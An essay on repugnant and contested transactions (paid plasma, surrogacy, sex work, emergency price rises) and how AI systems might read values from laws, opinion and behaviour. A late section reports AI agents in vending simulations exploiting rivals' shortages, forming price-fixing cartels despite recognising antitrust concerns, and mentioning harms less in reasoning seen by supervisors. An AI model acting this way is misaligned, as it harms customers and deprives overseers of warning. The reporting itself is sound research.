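The worry about disease and the fear that payment would leave countries with fewer donors are both factual claims. They are associated with Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher who argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood could drive out altruistic donors and lower the quality of the supply. Economists were sceptical at first, but for decades many national blood agencies followed World Health Organization guidelines that opposed payment, largely on these two grounds.

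Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested the claim about supply in Gothenburg, Sweden. They randomly divided 262 students who were not already donors into three groups and invited them to take the health examination that new blood donors must pass. In the group offered no payment, 43 percent agreed, compared with 33 percent of those offered 50 kronor (about $7) and 44 percent of those who could either take the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

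That pattern fits Titmuss's theory, but the differences were not statistically significant. Among women, agreement fell from 52 to 30 percent with payment and recovered to 53 percent with the charity option, and these changes were significant. Among men, about a third agreed in every group. The result for women is suggestive at best, because the researchers had not predicted a difference between the sexes, and the drop was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level once they accounted for the students' field of study. The researchers also measured willingness to take a health check, not donations.

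Field studies of actual donations suggest the opposite. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and included a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the share of ineligible donors. However, a substantial part of the increase came from people who skipped a nearby drive that offered no reward, so results from a single drive would exaggerate the effect. In Argentina, *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues) found that only the more valuable rewards increased donations, again with no loss of safety.

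Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed this kind of evidence in 2013. Macis reports that 18 of the 19 rewards in the studies increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which surveys had found to be among the most popular ideas. The surveys were therefore a poor guide to what people did. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim's *Rewarding Altruism?*, an earlier report on their field experiment, did find one sign of the effect Titmuss feared: people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate later than people who received nothing.

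These studies are strong evidence against the general claim that rewards reduce donation, but they don't directly test cash for plasma. The rewards were mostly small items such as T-shirts and $5 gift cards, and people usually got them just for turning up to give ordinary blood. The best evidence on plasma supply comes from the trade itself. Roth (2026), in *Some major themes in Moral Economics*, observes that countries relying on unpaid donors almost always collect less plasma than they need. According to Hotchko, commercial collection in the European Union grew by 11.3 percent a year between 2020 and 2024, while non-profit collection also grew, by 2.8 percent a year. Companies opened more than 80 centres in that time, so payment may not explain all of the difference.

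The safety claim also has little support. Manufacturers now remove or inactivate viruses in plasma, which isn't possible with every blood product. Pant and colleagues' limited search found no reports of plasma medicines transmitting disease, whether the donors were paid or not.

Better information might not change many opponents' minds, though. Before they voted, respondents in the Canadian survey had read the argument that paid donors had supplied no contaminated plasma in 20 years. Opponents still gave disease an average rating of 68. Opponents who rated disease highly also tended to rate immorality highly. Some may believe payment is dangerous partly because they already think it is wrong.

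### What the evidence leaves standing

The European Union raises both kinds of objection in its 2024 regulation on substances of human origin, which covers blood and plasma but not solid organs. It supports unpaid donation partly because financial incentives can affect quality and safety. It also cites its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits making the human body a source of financial gain, and argues that unpaid donation respects human dignity and protects vulnerable people. Proof that paid plasma was safe would answer the first objection but not the objection based on dignity.

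The regulation came into force in August 2024 but does not apply until 7 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Standards of quality and safety for substances of human origin*. It bans financial incentives but lets countries compensate donors, up to a limit meant to leave the donors no richer or poorer. For example, a donation centre may give donors a pen but may not promise to pay for their funerals.

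The SoHO Coordination Board, which brings together national authorities, issued non-binding advice on these limits in January 2026 in its *Guidance on compensation criteria* (2026). It suggests covering only expenses and lost earnings, though countries may pay everyone a flat sum based, for example, on the median travel cost. Thirty euros could compensate a donor who drove a long way but give a profit to one who lives next door, so the future of the 30-to-40-euro fees may depend on how governments calculate a donor's losses.

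The EU also urges its members to collect more plasma through public and non-profit programmes. A country with a sincere objection to paying donors, even one that other needs can outweigh, would spend more to get unpaid plasma. But the EU's policy is weak evidence of such an objection, because the EU also wants to depend less on imports after the pandemic disrupted them, and a government with no moral objection could want the same.

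Evidence can also inform the concern for vulnerable donors, up to a point. Jaworski estimates that American centres paid an average of $65 per donation in 2025, and more than $4.7 billion in total. American rules allow two donations a week, so someone who donated that often all year could make about $6,800. Jaworski calls the payments a "shadow safety net". Davies (2025) reports that critics reply that the industry relies on people in financial distress. Both sides could accept that many donors need the money and still disagree about whether paying them helps or exploits them.

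Frequent donation also raises questions about donors' health. *Donating plasma for good reasons* (Cox, 2026) reports that the Spanish company Grifols paused collection across Canada in August 2026 after two people died following donations in Winnipeg. Health Canada said donation had not caused the deaths, but it ordered one clinic to correct its procedures.

### When conduct and professed values conflict

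Suppose a health ministry that bans paying donors asks an AI system to plan its plasma supply. If the system had learned only from the ministry's purchases, it might propose paying local donors, since the ministry already buys plasma from paid donors abroad and domestic collection would be more secure. If it had learned only from the ministry's statements, it might cancel the imports and leave patients without treatment. The ministry probably wants neither plan.

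The system should treat the imports as evidence of what the ministry does in a shortage, and consider more than one explanation for them. How much the imports count against the ministry's professed value depends on what the ministry would have had to give up to act on that value. Buying paid plasma is weak evidence of insincerity if patients would otherwise go untreated, but it would be strong evidence if the ministry had turned down equally good unpaid plasma at the same price.

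The system could also ask the ministry how much more it would pay for unpaid plasma, what it would do if imports stopped, and why it objects to payment. If the ministry is worried about disease, the safety record is relevant and might change the policy. If its concern is dignity, the system should keep the objection in the plan and show how many patients each option would leave untreated. The system also should not assume that the ministry speaks for the public, since the provincial bans in Canada did not reflect most people's values.

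## Surrogacy and sex work: where law and public opinion part

Canada's bans on paying plasma donors went against the stated views of most Canadians. If such conflicts are common, developers can't use a country's laws as a stand-in for its people's values. Surrogacy and sex work are a good test because some countries ban surrogacy and allow sex work, while others do the reverse.

In gestational surrogacy, a woman carries a child she is not genetically related to, for someone else to raise. Doctors create the embryo in a laboratory and place it in her womb. Some countries allow this but forbid paying the surrogate more than her expenses.

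### Four countries and three trades

Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, used online panels to survey about 500 people in each of Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States. Every respondent read three stories about Maria, a married mother in the Philippines, and James, who lives in a rich country. James lived in the respondent's own country in the German, Spanish and American surveys, and in the United States in the Philippine survey.

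- **Surrogacy:** James and his wife Erica pay Maria a year's average Filipino income to carry their genetic child. Maria's husband is out of work. Erica could have a baby but does not want to interrupt her modelling career.
- **Prostitution:** James, who is unmarried in this story, often visits the Philippines for work and pays Maria the same amount for sex.
- **International kidney exchange:** A patient and donor from a rich country swap kidneys with a pair from a poorer country who can't afford a transplant, and the rich country's insurer pays for both operations out of what it saves on dialysis.

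Respondents said whether each exchange should be legal or illegal and how strongly they felt about it. They also rated, from 0 to 100, whether it was ethical, whether the couple was using Maria, and whether that was an ethical problem.

The table compares their answers with the laws at the time.

| Country | Surrogacy | Prostitution | International kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Banned, but most would allow it | Legal, and most would allow it | Banned, but most would allow it |
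| Spain | Banned, but most would allow it | Legal, with opinion evenly split | Banned, but most would allow it |
| Philippines | Legal, and most would allow it | Banned, and most would ban it | Legal, and most would allow it |
| United States | Legal, and most would allow it | Banned, and most would ban it | Legal, and most would allow it |

Most respondents would have lifted four of the six bans in the table. In no case did the law allow something that a clear majority would have banned. A system that copied these laws would have been stricter than the public in four cases out of twelve, and never clearly more permissive. The majorities were also sizable. At least three-quarters of respondents in every country would allow the kidney exchange, and a summary from the Cato Institute puts support for surrogacy above 60 percent in all four countries.

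These figures come from answers to particular stories. The researchers gave Erica a career motive because some bans make an exception for infertility. Support might have been higher for a couple who could not have children otherwise. Some respondents may have objected to the prostitution story because Maria is married. The legal question was also a forced choice, with no option to legalise only unpaid surrogacy, which is the law in some countries. The Filipino sample was far from typical, since half of it was under 25 and nearly two-thirds had a degree. In Spain, a larger representative survey of 3,752 people had a similar result, with 58 percent in favour of a law to regulate surrogacy.

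### Why the bans persist

A ban can survive without majority support if its supporters care more than its opponents. That does not seem to explain the bans on surrogacy. Among Germans who would allow surrogacy, 81 percent felt strongly, compared with 72 percent of those who would ban it, and Roth and Wang found no significant difference in the other countries. On prostitution, however, 91 percent of those in the Philippines who would ban it felt strongly, compared with 75 percent of those who would allow it, and Spain and the United States had similar gaps.

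The bans might also be left over from a time when most people agreed with them. If so, we would expect younger people to be more willing to lift them, but respondents under 35 were not. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because opinion may have shifted equally at every age. Roth and Wang suggest looking instead at organised groups, such as professions or religious bodies, that can influence legislation when the public has no strong view.

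Respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to support surrogacy if they lived where it was legal, and 17 points more likely to support legal prostitution if they lived where that was legal. People may come to accept what their law allows, or the law may partly reflect what they accept. Data from only four countries can't settle which, especially because the law on all three trades in Germany and Spain is the opposite of the law in the Philippines and the United States.

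### Legal is not the same as ethical

Majorities in Germany and Spain would allow surrogacy, yet respondents there gave it average ethics ratings of 45 and 46 out of 100. Some of them evidently had doubts about it but did not want to ban it. A developer who asked Germans "Is this ethical?" could therefore build a system less favorable to surrogacy than one who asked the same raters "Should this be legal?"

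Averaging across countries hides further differences. American respondents gave surrogacy an average ethics rating of 62 and Filipinos 55, while the averages in Germany and Spain were below the midpoint. Counting each country equally, the overall average is 52, so a single global score would be slightly favourable.

Filipino respondents were the most inclined to think the couple was using Maria as a surrogate, with an average rating of 66 compared with 45 among Americans. But they rated this lower as an ethical problem, at 49 compared with 55 in Germany and Spain, and they supported legal surrogacy about as much as Americans did. For prostitution, their ratings on both questions were high, at 77 and 74. So a European ban meant to protect women like Maria from surrogacy would have gone against what most of these Filipinos wanted, though few young graduates are in her position.

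### How the laws have changed

Roth and Wang predicted that efforts to lift or get around bans on surrogacy would increasingly succeed. New York had just legalised paid surrogacy when they wrote. Since then, several governments have moved towards tighter restrictions, and some want to stop people from going abroad for surrogacy.

Italy went furthest. It had already banned surrogacy at home, and in October 2024 its parliament made it a crime for Italian citizens to use a surrogate in another country, even one where surrogacy is legal. Offenders face up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €1 million.

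Germany still bans surrogacy. Bundestäglich's *Gesetzentwurf zum Verbot von Ersatzmutterschaft im In- und Ausland* (2026) records a November 2026 parliamentary debate in which a speaker for the far-right AfD explained that the law punishes the doctor who transfers the embryo and the agent who brings the parties together. The AfD wants to extend the ban to surrogacy abroad. Other speakers recalled a controversy that summer over the conservative politician Jens Spahn, who had used a surrogate, and one from the Left party complained that people with enough money can often get around the rules.

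Spain's 2006 statute, quoted in Mètode (2011), makes any surrogacy contract void, paid or unpaid, and treats the woman who gives birth as the legal mother. Britain and Denmark allow surrogacy under certain conditions, and Ukraine permits it fully, according to *Improving future care*, a study of German medical students.

Some countries that supply surrogates to foreigners may stop. *Intending parents left 'distressed' as Georgia plans surrogacy ban* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Georgia is planning a ban, and KP.UA's *Сурогатне материнство тільки для українців, іноземцям хочуть закрити доступ до програми* describes a proposal to restrict Ukraine's programmes to Ukrainians. In Britain, MPs declined in October 2026 to fast-track reform despite a petition with more than 113,000 signatures, according to Evangelicals Now's *Surrogacy reform calls are rebuffed amid ethical concerns* (2026).

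The United States regulates surrogacy state by state. *The UN General Assembly issues a call for surrogacy to be outlawed* (2025), a post on Roth's blog, describes it as legal throughout the country, though some states restrict payment. Luthra (2026) describes a new campaign against surrogacy in *Why abortion opponents are turning their attention to banning surrogacy*, so it may not stay legal everywhere.

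In *Violence against women and girls, its causes and consequences* (2025), Reem Alsalem, the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, calls on countries to work towards ending surrogacy in all its forms. Until then, she recommends rules modelled on the Nordic approach to prostitution, with penalties for the commissioning parents and the agencies, according to BMJ Group's blog post *UN calls for ban on all forms of surrogacy*. The post's title overstates the UN's position, because Alsalem is an independent expert and the General Assembly had received her report but not adopted it. Critics reply that blanket bans could hurt the women they are meant to protect, as IPS's *New Report Investigates Violence Against Women and Girls Through Surrogacy* (2025) notes. Italy hosted a UN event on the subject in October 2025 and later held another with the Holy See, according to a United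 Nations transcript.

The Nordic approach, which began in Sweden, punishes people who buy sex but not those who sell it. American states can generally prosecute both buyers and sellers, except in some rural counties in Nevada. Germany and Spain let self-employed adults sell sex. Roth and Wang cite a study of more than 100 countries which found that between 1960 and 2015 legislators passed more laws banning surrogacy and prostitution, and also more laws authorising them.

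Roth and Wang may still have read the public correctly in 2020. Opinion may have changed since, or governments may have passed and proposed these restrictions without majority support, as Roth and Wang's survey suggests some had done before.

### Who people think gains

Many supporters of bans argue that the trade harms the woman who sells. Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado tested in two stages whether the public believes this.

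In a pre-test, 242 Americans each rated how morally permissible it was to buy and sell eight goods or services from a list of 21. The researchers split the list at the midpoint of the scale, and classed surrogacy, sex work and kidneys as contested, along with warehouse labour, which hardly anyone proposes to ban.

A different group of 105 Americans then read 14 short scenarios in random order. In one, Charlotte pays Isabella $35 for a shirt. After each scenario, they said whether the buyer and the seller were better off, worse off or the same as before.

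Respondents saw a gain for both sides in only 34 percent of judgements about contested trades. The figure for ordinary trades, such as buying a shirt, was not significantly higher at 39 percent, so many people apparently doubt that even these trades benefit both sides.

For contested trades, respondents thought that only the seller gained in 25 percent of judgements, that only the buyer gained in 14 percent, and that both lost in 12 percent. In most of the rest, they thought at least one party was unaffected. The sellers' lead is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the first two figures as 15 and 12 percent. Respondents saw the seller as the winner more often than the buyer in surrogacy and sex work, but not in kidney sales or warehouse labour. Unusually many respondents thought sex work left both sides worse off.

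Still, respondents judged the seller worse off in about a fifth of contested trades, compared with 8 percent of ordinary ones. Someone who opposes surrogacy because she thinks Maria will end up worse off disputes a fact as well as a value. Another opponent may accept that Maria gains and still think that nobody should sell a pregnancy.

Evidence about how surrogates fare could change the first opponent's mind but not the second's, as with the disease and dignity objections in the plasma debate. A system that records only "opposed" can't distinguish the two opponents.

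The study can't show how many opponents are of each kind, because the people who judged who gained did not say whether they opposed the trades, and there were only four contested goods. Roth and Wang asked the same people several questions, so their data help a little. Among Americans and Filipinos, believing that the couple used Maria as a surrogate had almost no connection with wanting a ban once the researchers accounted for whether respondents considered it an ethical problem. In Germany, that belief had some connection with wanting a ban, but a weaker one than the ethical concern had.

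### What language models do across countries

A model that knows a country's norms may still fail to use them. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and tested models on them in English, Chinese and Spanish. One of the taboos is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful.

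Some questions were directly about a taboo, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. In others, the taboo was embedded in a harmless-looking request, for example for a cheerful note to go with the hat. The model passed if its response identified the problem and failed if it overlooked, normalised or endorsed the behaviour.

The models failed 64 to 92 percent of the hidden tests, depending on the model and language. The researchers then checked, for two models, whether a lack of knowledge about the taboos explained the failures. The table shows the share of cases in which the model correctly identified the taboo when asked directly but broke it anyway.

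| Model | English | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 49% | 61% |

When questioned in English, GPT-4o-mini recognised about 95 percent of the taboos but respected only 27 percent of them in practice. Unexpectedly, several models broke more taboos when the culture was close to the one associated with the question's language than when it was distant. An assistant could therefore be more careful about a foreign country's norms than about those of the user's own.

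Additional training on examples of how to handle hidden taboos, together with questions adapted from the World Values Survey, raised the share of taboos that Qwen3-8B respected in English tests from 29 to 75 percent. Training on the taboo examples alone also reduced violations, but it made the model worse at answering direct questions because the model began to identify taboos where there were none.

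These were small or older models, released by 2025, so the rates may not apply to the best systems of late 2026. Most of the examples also concern manners rather than buying and selling. But the gap between what a model knows and what it uses still matters for repugnant transactions. A developer who tests only whether a model can state Germany's surrogacy law won't learn whether it considers that law when a user asks for help with a surrogacy contract.

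Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, found a similar gap in advice about reproduction. In mid-2025, they asked eight models 986 questions based on Chinese regulations on subjects such as egg and sperm donation. They did not report results for surrogacy separately. On the 906 open-ended questions, the share of answers that broke the rules or gave unsafe guidance ranged from 3.75 percent for the largest DeepSeek model to 29.9 percent for a much smaller version. The share was 4.75 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16 percent for GPT-4 Turbo.

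GPT-4 Turbo cited a relevant law or guideline in only 7 of its 906 answers, though the researchers say the models could recite the regulations when asked. The scores are approximate because another model assigned them, and its scores matched the reference scores about 88 percent of the time.

"Unsafe" here partly means against Chinese rules, such as the limit of five women per sperm donor. The same advice could be lawful in another country, so training a model to score well on this test would also teach it to follow China's rules in particular.

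### Four answers to the same request

An AI system asked to help with a trade that is legal in one place and illegal in another could follow the law where the trade takes place, the law for such trades within the user's own country, majority opinion in that country, or the user's wishes. The table applies these rules to four requests, using Roth and Wang's surveys for majority opinion.

| Request | Law where the trade happens | User's home law | Majority at home | User's wish |
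|---|---|---|---|---|
| German couple seek a surrogate in California | Help | Refuse | Help | Help |
| German couple seek a surrogate in Germany | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Help |
| American wants to pay for sex in Germany | Help | Refuse | Refuse | Help |
| American couple seek a surrogate in California | Help | Help | Help | Help |

Only the last request gets the same answer under all four rules. The first and third requests differ only in majority opinion, so a developer who assumed that a country's law reflected its values would refuse both and misjudge what most Germans think. A developer who followed only the user's wishes would help everyone in the table and ignore third-party objections.

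The user's wish is not always a clear guide either, because a surrogacy arrangement has at least two sides and any of them might consult the system. PBS News' *Custody fight erupts after surrogate refuses abortion for baby with heart condition* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Texas court heard a dispute between a California couple and their surrogate, who had refused an abortion, over a newborn with a serious heart condition. All of them presumably wanted the arrangement when it began. A system that served its user would later have helped whichever side consulted it against the other.

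Whichever rule a system follows, it should not conceal the others from the user. It can tell the German couple that surrogacy is illegal at home, that they may have trouble bringing the child back, and that most Germans in a 2020 survey would have allowed it, although many had ethical doubts. An Italian couple need a more urgent warning because they could go to prison. Whether the system should then help either couple find a surrogate is a separate question, and the system can't infer what the public would want from a statute alone.

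## Raising prices in an emergency

People can be angry when a shop raises the price of its snow shovels the morning after a blizzard. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to sell a shovel, though many people think it is wrong to sell a kidney or to charge for surrogacy. The objection here is to the price and its timing, so a system with only a list of forbidden goods would miss it.

Even a buyer who needs a shovel in an emergency and willingly pays the higher price may think the shop has treated her unfairly.

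### The snow-shovel question

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone. One question began, "A hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 ..." Respondents could rate the increase as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Of the 107 people who heard the question, 82 percent chose unfair or very unfair.

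The researchers explain such answers with the idea of a reference transaction, usually the most recent price or the going rate. Customers feel entitled to that price and accept that the shop is entitled to its usual profit. They therefore think a shop may raise prices to protect its profit, but not to increase it at their expense. The table applies this idea to other cases.

| What the seller does | Called it unfair |
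|---|---|
| Passes on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce | 21% |
| Raises the price of peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price rises | 79% |
| Charges $200 above list price for a scarce car | 71% |
| Ends a $200 discount on a scarce car | 42% |
| Auctions the last popular doll before Christmas | 74% |
| Auctions the doll and gives the proceeds to UNICEF | 21% |
| Raises a tenant's rent by an extra $40 on learning that her new job is nearby | 91% |

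People can object to a price increase even when customers are not in distress. When a grocer charged 25 percent extra for Red Delicious apples during a shortage, 63 percent of respondents called it unfair, although other apples were plentiful. People also accept some increases that cause hardship. Three-quarters accepted a landlord raising the rent of a tenant on a fixed income to cover higher costs, even though she would have to move.

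### The case for letting prices rise

Suppose a shop has ten snow shovels left and thirty people want one. At $15, the first ten in the queue get them, including a few who could manage with an old shovel. If the price rises to $20, some of those few won't buy one, which leaves more for others. The higher price also gives traders a reason to bring shovels from a town without snow, or to stock more next winter. A price cap weakens both effects. *Is the Price Right?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2022) cites the economist George Stigler's remark that blaming prices for scarcity is like blaming a thermometer for the heat.

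One reply is that extra supply takes time. If no truck can arrive that morning, the higher price only changes who gets the ten shovels. What people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A rich man who would pay $60 to save himself some trouble can outbid a nurse who can spare only $25 and must drive to a hospital. Elias and colleagues cite theoretical work in which price controls and rationing can be better for society when inequality is high and the regulator cares a lot about equity.

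The shop could keep the price at $15 and sell one shovel per customer. That would prevent hoarding but would not bring shovels from the next town. The fairness norm can therefore do harm even where no law enforces it. Elias and colleagues cite evidence that sellers who hold prices down to protect their reputations can cause shortages.

The doll auction suggests a compromise in which a shop charges the higher price and gives the extra money away. The doll went to the highest bidder in both versions, so most objectors seem to have minded the store's profit more than the way it chose the buyer. This arrangement would still ration the shovels by price, but it would remove the financial reward for bringing in more. People may also feel differently about medicine than about a doll.

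### How far explanation changes minds

People might object to price rises only because they overlook the benefits. Elias and colleagues tested this in spring 2021 with 7,612 Americans and Canadians. Each respondent read two versions of a story about a surge in demand for one of four products. The company raised the product's price fivefold in one version, and the government capped it at its old level in the other. Respondents chose which they would prefer in their own country.

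The researchers also randomly varied whether the story described the economic consequences. In the hand sanitiser story, the high price led the company to move stock to the area with the shortage, and 80 percent of customers got some. Under the cap, the company left the stock where it was, and only 50 percent of customers got any.

| Product | Price rise | Preferred the free price, consequences not described | Preferred the free price, consequences described |
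|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $200 to $1,000 | 11.4% | 33.4% |
| Treadmill | $200 to $1,000 | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Hand sanitiser | $4 to $20 | 14.1% | 45.9% |
| Hand moisturiser | $4 to $20 | 22.4% | 46.1% |
| All four | | 20.7% | 43.5% |

The explanation more than doubled support for uncapped prices, but most people still preferred the cap. For sanitiser, 54 percent chose the cap after reading that it would leave half the customers without any, while the higher price would leave a fifth without. They had read about the benefits of the higher price, so ignorance of those benefits can't explain their choice.

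The medicine results are harder to interpret, because someone who cared only about patients could also have chosen the cap. At the free price, 30 percent of patients were treated in the first year and 80 percent in the second, after competitors had entered the market. Under the cap, 50 percent were treated each year. If 100 patients need treatment every year, 110 are treated over two years at the free price and 100 under the cap. But under the cap, 20 more are treated in the first year, when some may be unable to wait.

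Respondents also rated each version from −10 to +10. They rated free prices −4.4 for fairness to customers and +1.8 for fairness to the company. Their overall moral rating of free prices was −4.3, so they apparently judged them from the customer's side. Describing the consequences somewhat raised the rating of free prices for fairness to customers and lowered the cap's rating by about twice as much. Many of those who changed their minds may still have disliked the price rise but decided that the cap was worse.

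Whether the surge came from a pandemic made no clear difference to people's choices. Mentioning that the company's costs had risen increased support for free prices by only about 5 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the lettuce result, but the grocer raised his price by exactly the extra cost, while these companies charged five times as much and the story did not say how much their costs had risen.

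Seven months later, the researchers invited people back, and about 38 percent of those invited took the survey. People who had not read about the consequences the first time became more favourable to free prices after reading about them. When the researchers repeated the dollar test from their kidney survey, supporters of caps were 25 percent more likely to turn down a donation to a foundation that opposes price controls. The published version, *Is the Price Right?* (2026), concludes that the gap between standard economic thinking and the public's values persists even when the gains are explicit.

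### Asking a language model

Horton put the snow-shovel question to GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI has since retired, in the first draft of a 2023 paper. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) report a newer run with GPT-4, also now an old model, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They raised the price from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100 and gave the model one of six political identities (socialist, leftist, liberal, moderate, conservative or libertarian). They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations of price and identity.

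The left-leaning identities always judged the original rise to $20 unfair or very unfair, while the conservative and libertarian identities were more accepting of it. Larger increases generally got worse ratings, and even the conservative identities occasionally condemned charging $100 for the shovel.

The 1986 study was probably in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also tried other goods and events, such as a bakery that charges more for bread before a holiday. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write scenarios designed to produce different answers. The political pattern mostly held, although in translation GPT-4's answers were more lenient under the "liberal" identity than under the "moderate" one.

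GPT-4 had therefore learned something general about the norm, but we can't use its answers to estimate how many people hold it. In about half the combinations, it gave the same answer all 100 times. To reproduce the original 82 percent, a researcher would have to choose the right mix of identities, but Kahneman and colleagues did not report their respondents' politics.

### Knowing the norm and setting the price

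A model that calls the $20 shovel price unfair when asked may still charge $20 when it runs the shop. Suppose the shop bought 40 shovels for $10 each and can sell them all after the storm at either $15 or $20. Its profit is $200 at the lower price and $400 at the higher one. A model told to maximise profit can predict exactly how many people will call the higher price unfair, but their opinion will not affect its choice of price unless it affects sales.

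Customers' anger over a price rise often affects sales. In the telephone surveys, 68 percent said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. If angry customers would later cost the shop more than $200 in profit, a shop that maximises long-term profit would keep the price at $15. But this restraint disappears when the customers are passing through or never learn what the shop used to charge.

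Researchers' instructions to pricing agents can make this worse. One prompt in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) makes long-run profit the top priority and forbids actions that undermine profitability. A model that followed it literally would treat fairness only as a means to profit.

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has had several models run competing vending machines. When a rival machine ran out of Kit Kats, Claude Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75 percent, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Futurism instead describes Claude selling chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. In both accounts, Claude profited from a rival's shortage. Almost all of Kahneman and colleagues' respondents condemned a store that did something similar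 when its only competitor had to close.

Later models also set prices in ways they had reason to think were wrong. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Opus 4.8 asking whether other agents might report it for collusion. The model then agreed to a scheme and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in other simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law and later proposed price floors anyway.

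Some of this may be specific to simulations, because Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination and might have been more careful with real customers. But the same gap between judgement and action appears in other tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets in 40 scenarios, and the models often judged their own actions unethical afterwards. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models chose harmful memes more often when their economic survival was at stake, by an average of about 15 percentage points. The frontier models also mentioned the harm far less often in their reasoning, so a supervisor reading it would get less warning.

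Models can, by contrast, be stricter than people when they are outside observers. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), older models and human volunteers watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up some of their own points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14. The vending tests used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model's strictness as a judge is poor evidence of how it would behave as a seller.

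AI sellers do not always charge high prices either. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found competitive prices in some set-ups, which gave the agents summaries of past prices and let them see their rivals' prices, and nearly monopoly prices in others. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), most of the models told to maximise their profits chose to start high and then match their rivals, which kept prices up. One of them, GLM-5, reached higher prices than any group of human sellers when it reasoned before answering.

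None of these experiments included a storm or another public emergency, and there seems to be no direct test of whether AI sellers avoid raising prices in one. An easy test would have a model set shovel prices through a winter with one blizzard, instructed in some runs to maximise profit and in others to treat customers fairly. Researchers could also vary whether customers return, to distinguish a model that follows the norm from one that limits prices only to keep business.

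### Prices for one customer at a time

A blizzard raises everyone's demand, but software can also estimate how badly a particular customer needs something. Surveillance pricing uses personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. The rent increase for the tenant with the nearby job is an early example, and 91 percent objected to it, the largest majority in the table.

New York's city council cited a whistleblower who alleged that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, notes that public evidence of the practice is limited. But one reporter found that hotel sites offered the same New York rooms for less when he made his browser appear to be in Phoenix rather than San Francisco. George Slover of the Center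 for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers find being sized up this way "viscerally offensive".

American lawmakers have responded quickly, introducing more than 100 bills on data-driven pricing in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's overview *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). The table shows the main results.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Businesses must disclose that they set a price with personal data | Passed in 2025 |
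| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge more for untaxed food | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not personalise prices; other businesses must disclose increases | Applies from February 2027 |
| New Jersey | No one may personalise grocery prices | Applies from August 2027 |
| Seattle | Ban on surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
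| New York City | Ban covering goods and services in general | Council passed it in November 2026 |

Most of these laws allow loyalty schemes and openly advertised discounts. New York State's disclosure law faced a legal challenge as of January 2026 (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). The state legislature has since passed a stricter bill, which the governor had not signed by mid-November. New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for its ban, which takes effect a year after it becomes law (*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has proposed requiring disclosure in some circumstances, and in October it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

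The new laws would not stop a shop from charging everybody $20 for a shovel after a storm, because that price is not personalised. Most American states have separate laws against price gouging, which typically limit price increases on essential goods once officials have declared an emergency. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes other rules, in California and Connecticut, on pricing tools that use competitors' data. To comply with all these laws, a pricing system has to account for who the customer is, whether there is an emergency and where its data came from.

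### What willingness to pay leaves out

The telephone answers roughly fit a simple rule. Let *p* be the new price, *p₀* the reference price, and *Δc* the increase in what this particular item cost the seller. Most people accept the new price if

$$p - p_0 \le \Delta c$$

The lettuce passes, because its price and the shop's cost both rose by 30 cents. The shovel fails, because its price rose by $5 and the shop's cost did not change. If the wholesale price had also risen by $5, the same $20 shovel would have passed. The rule leaves out a lot, including the UNICEF auction, but it explains why peanut butter already on the shelf should keep its old price.

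The rule does not include *v*, the most the buyer would pay. She buys whenever *p* is no higher than *v*. If she would pay $30, she buys the $20 shovel whether the shop raised the price because its wholesaler did or because of a storm, and the shop's records show the same buyer, good and price either way. Suppose the storm then raises *v* to $50 while *p₀* and *Δc* stay the same. A system that learns only from purchases will infer that it can charge more, just when most people think it should not.

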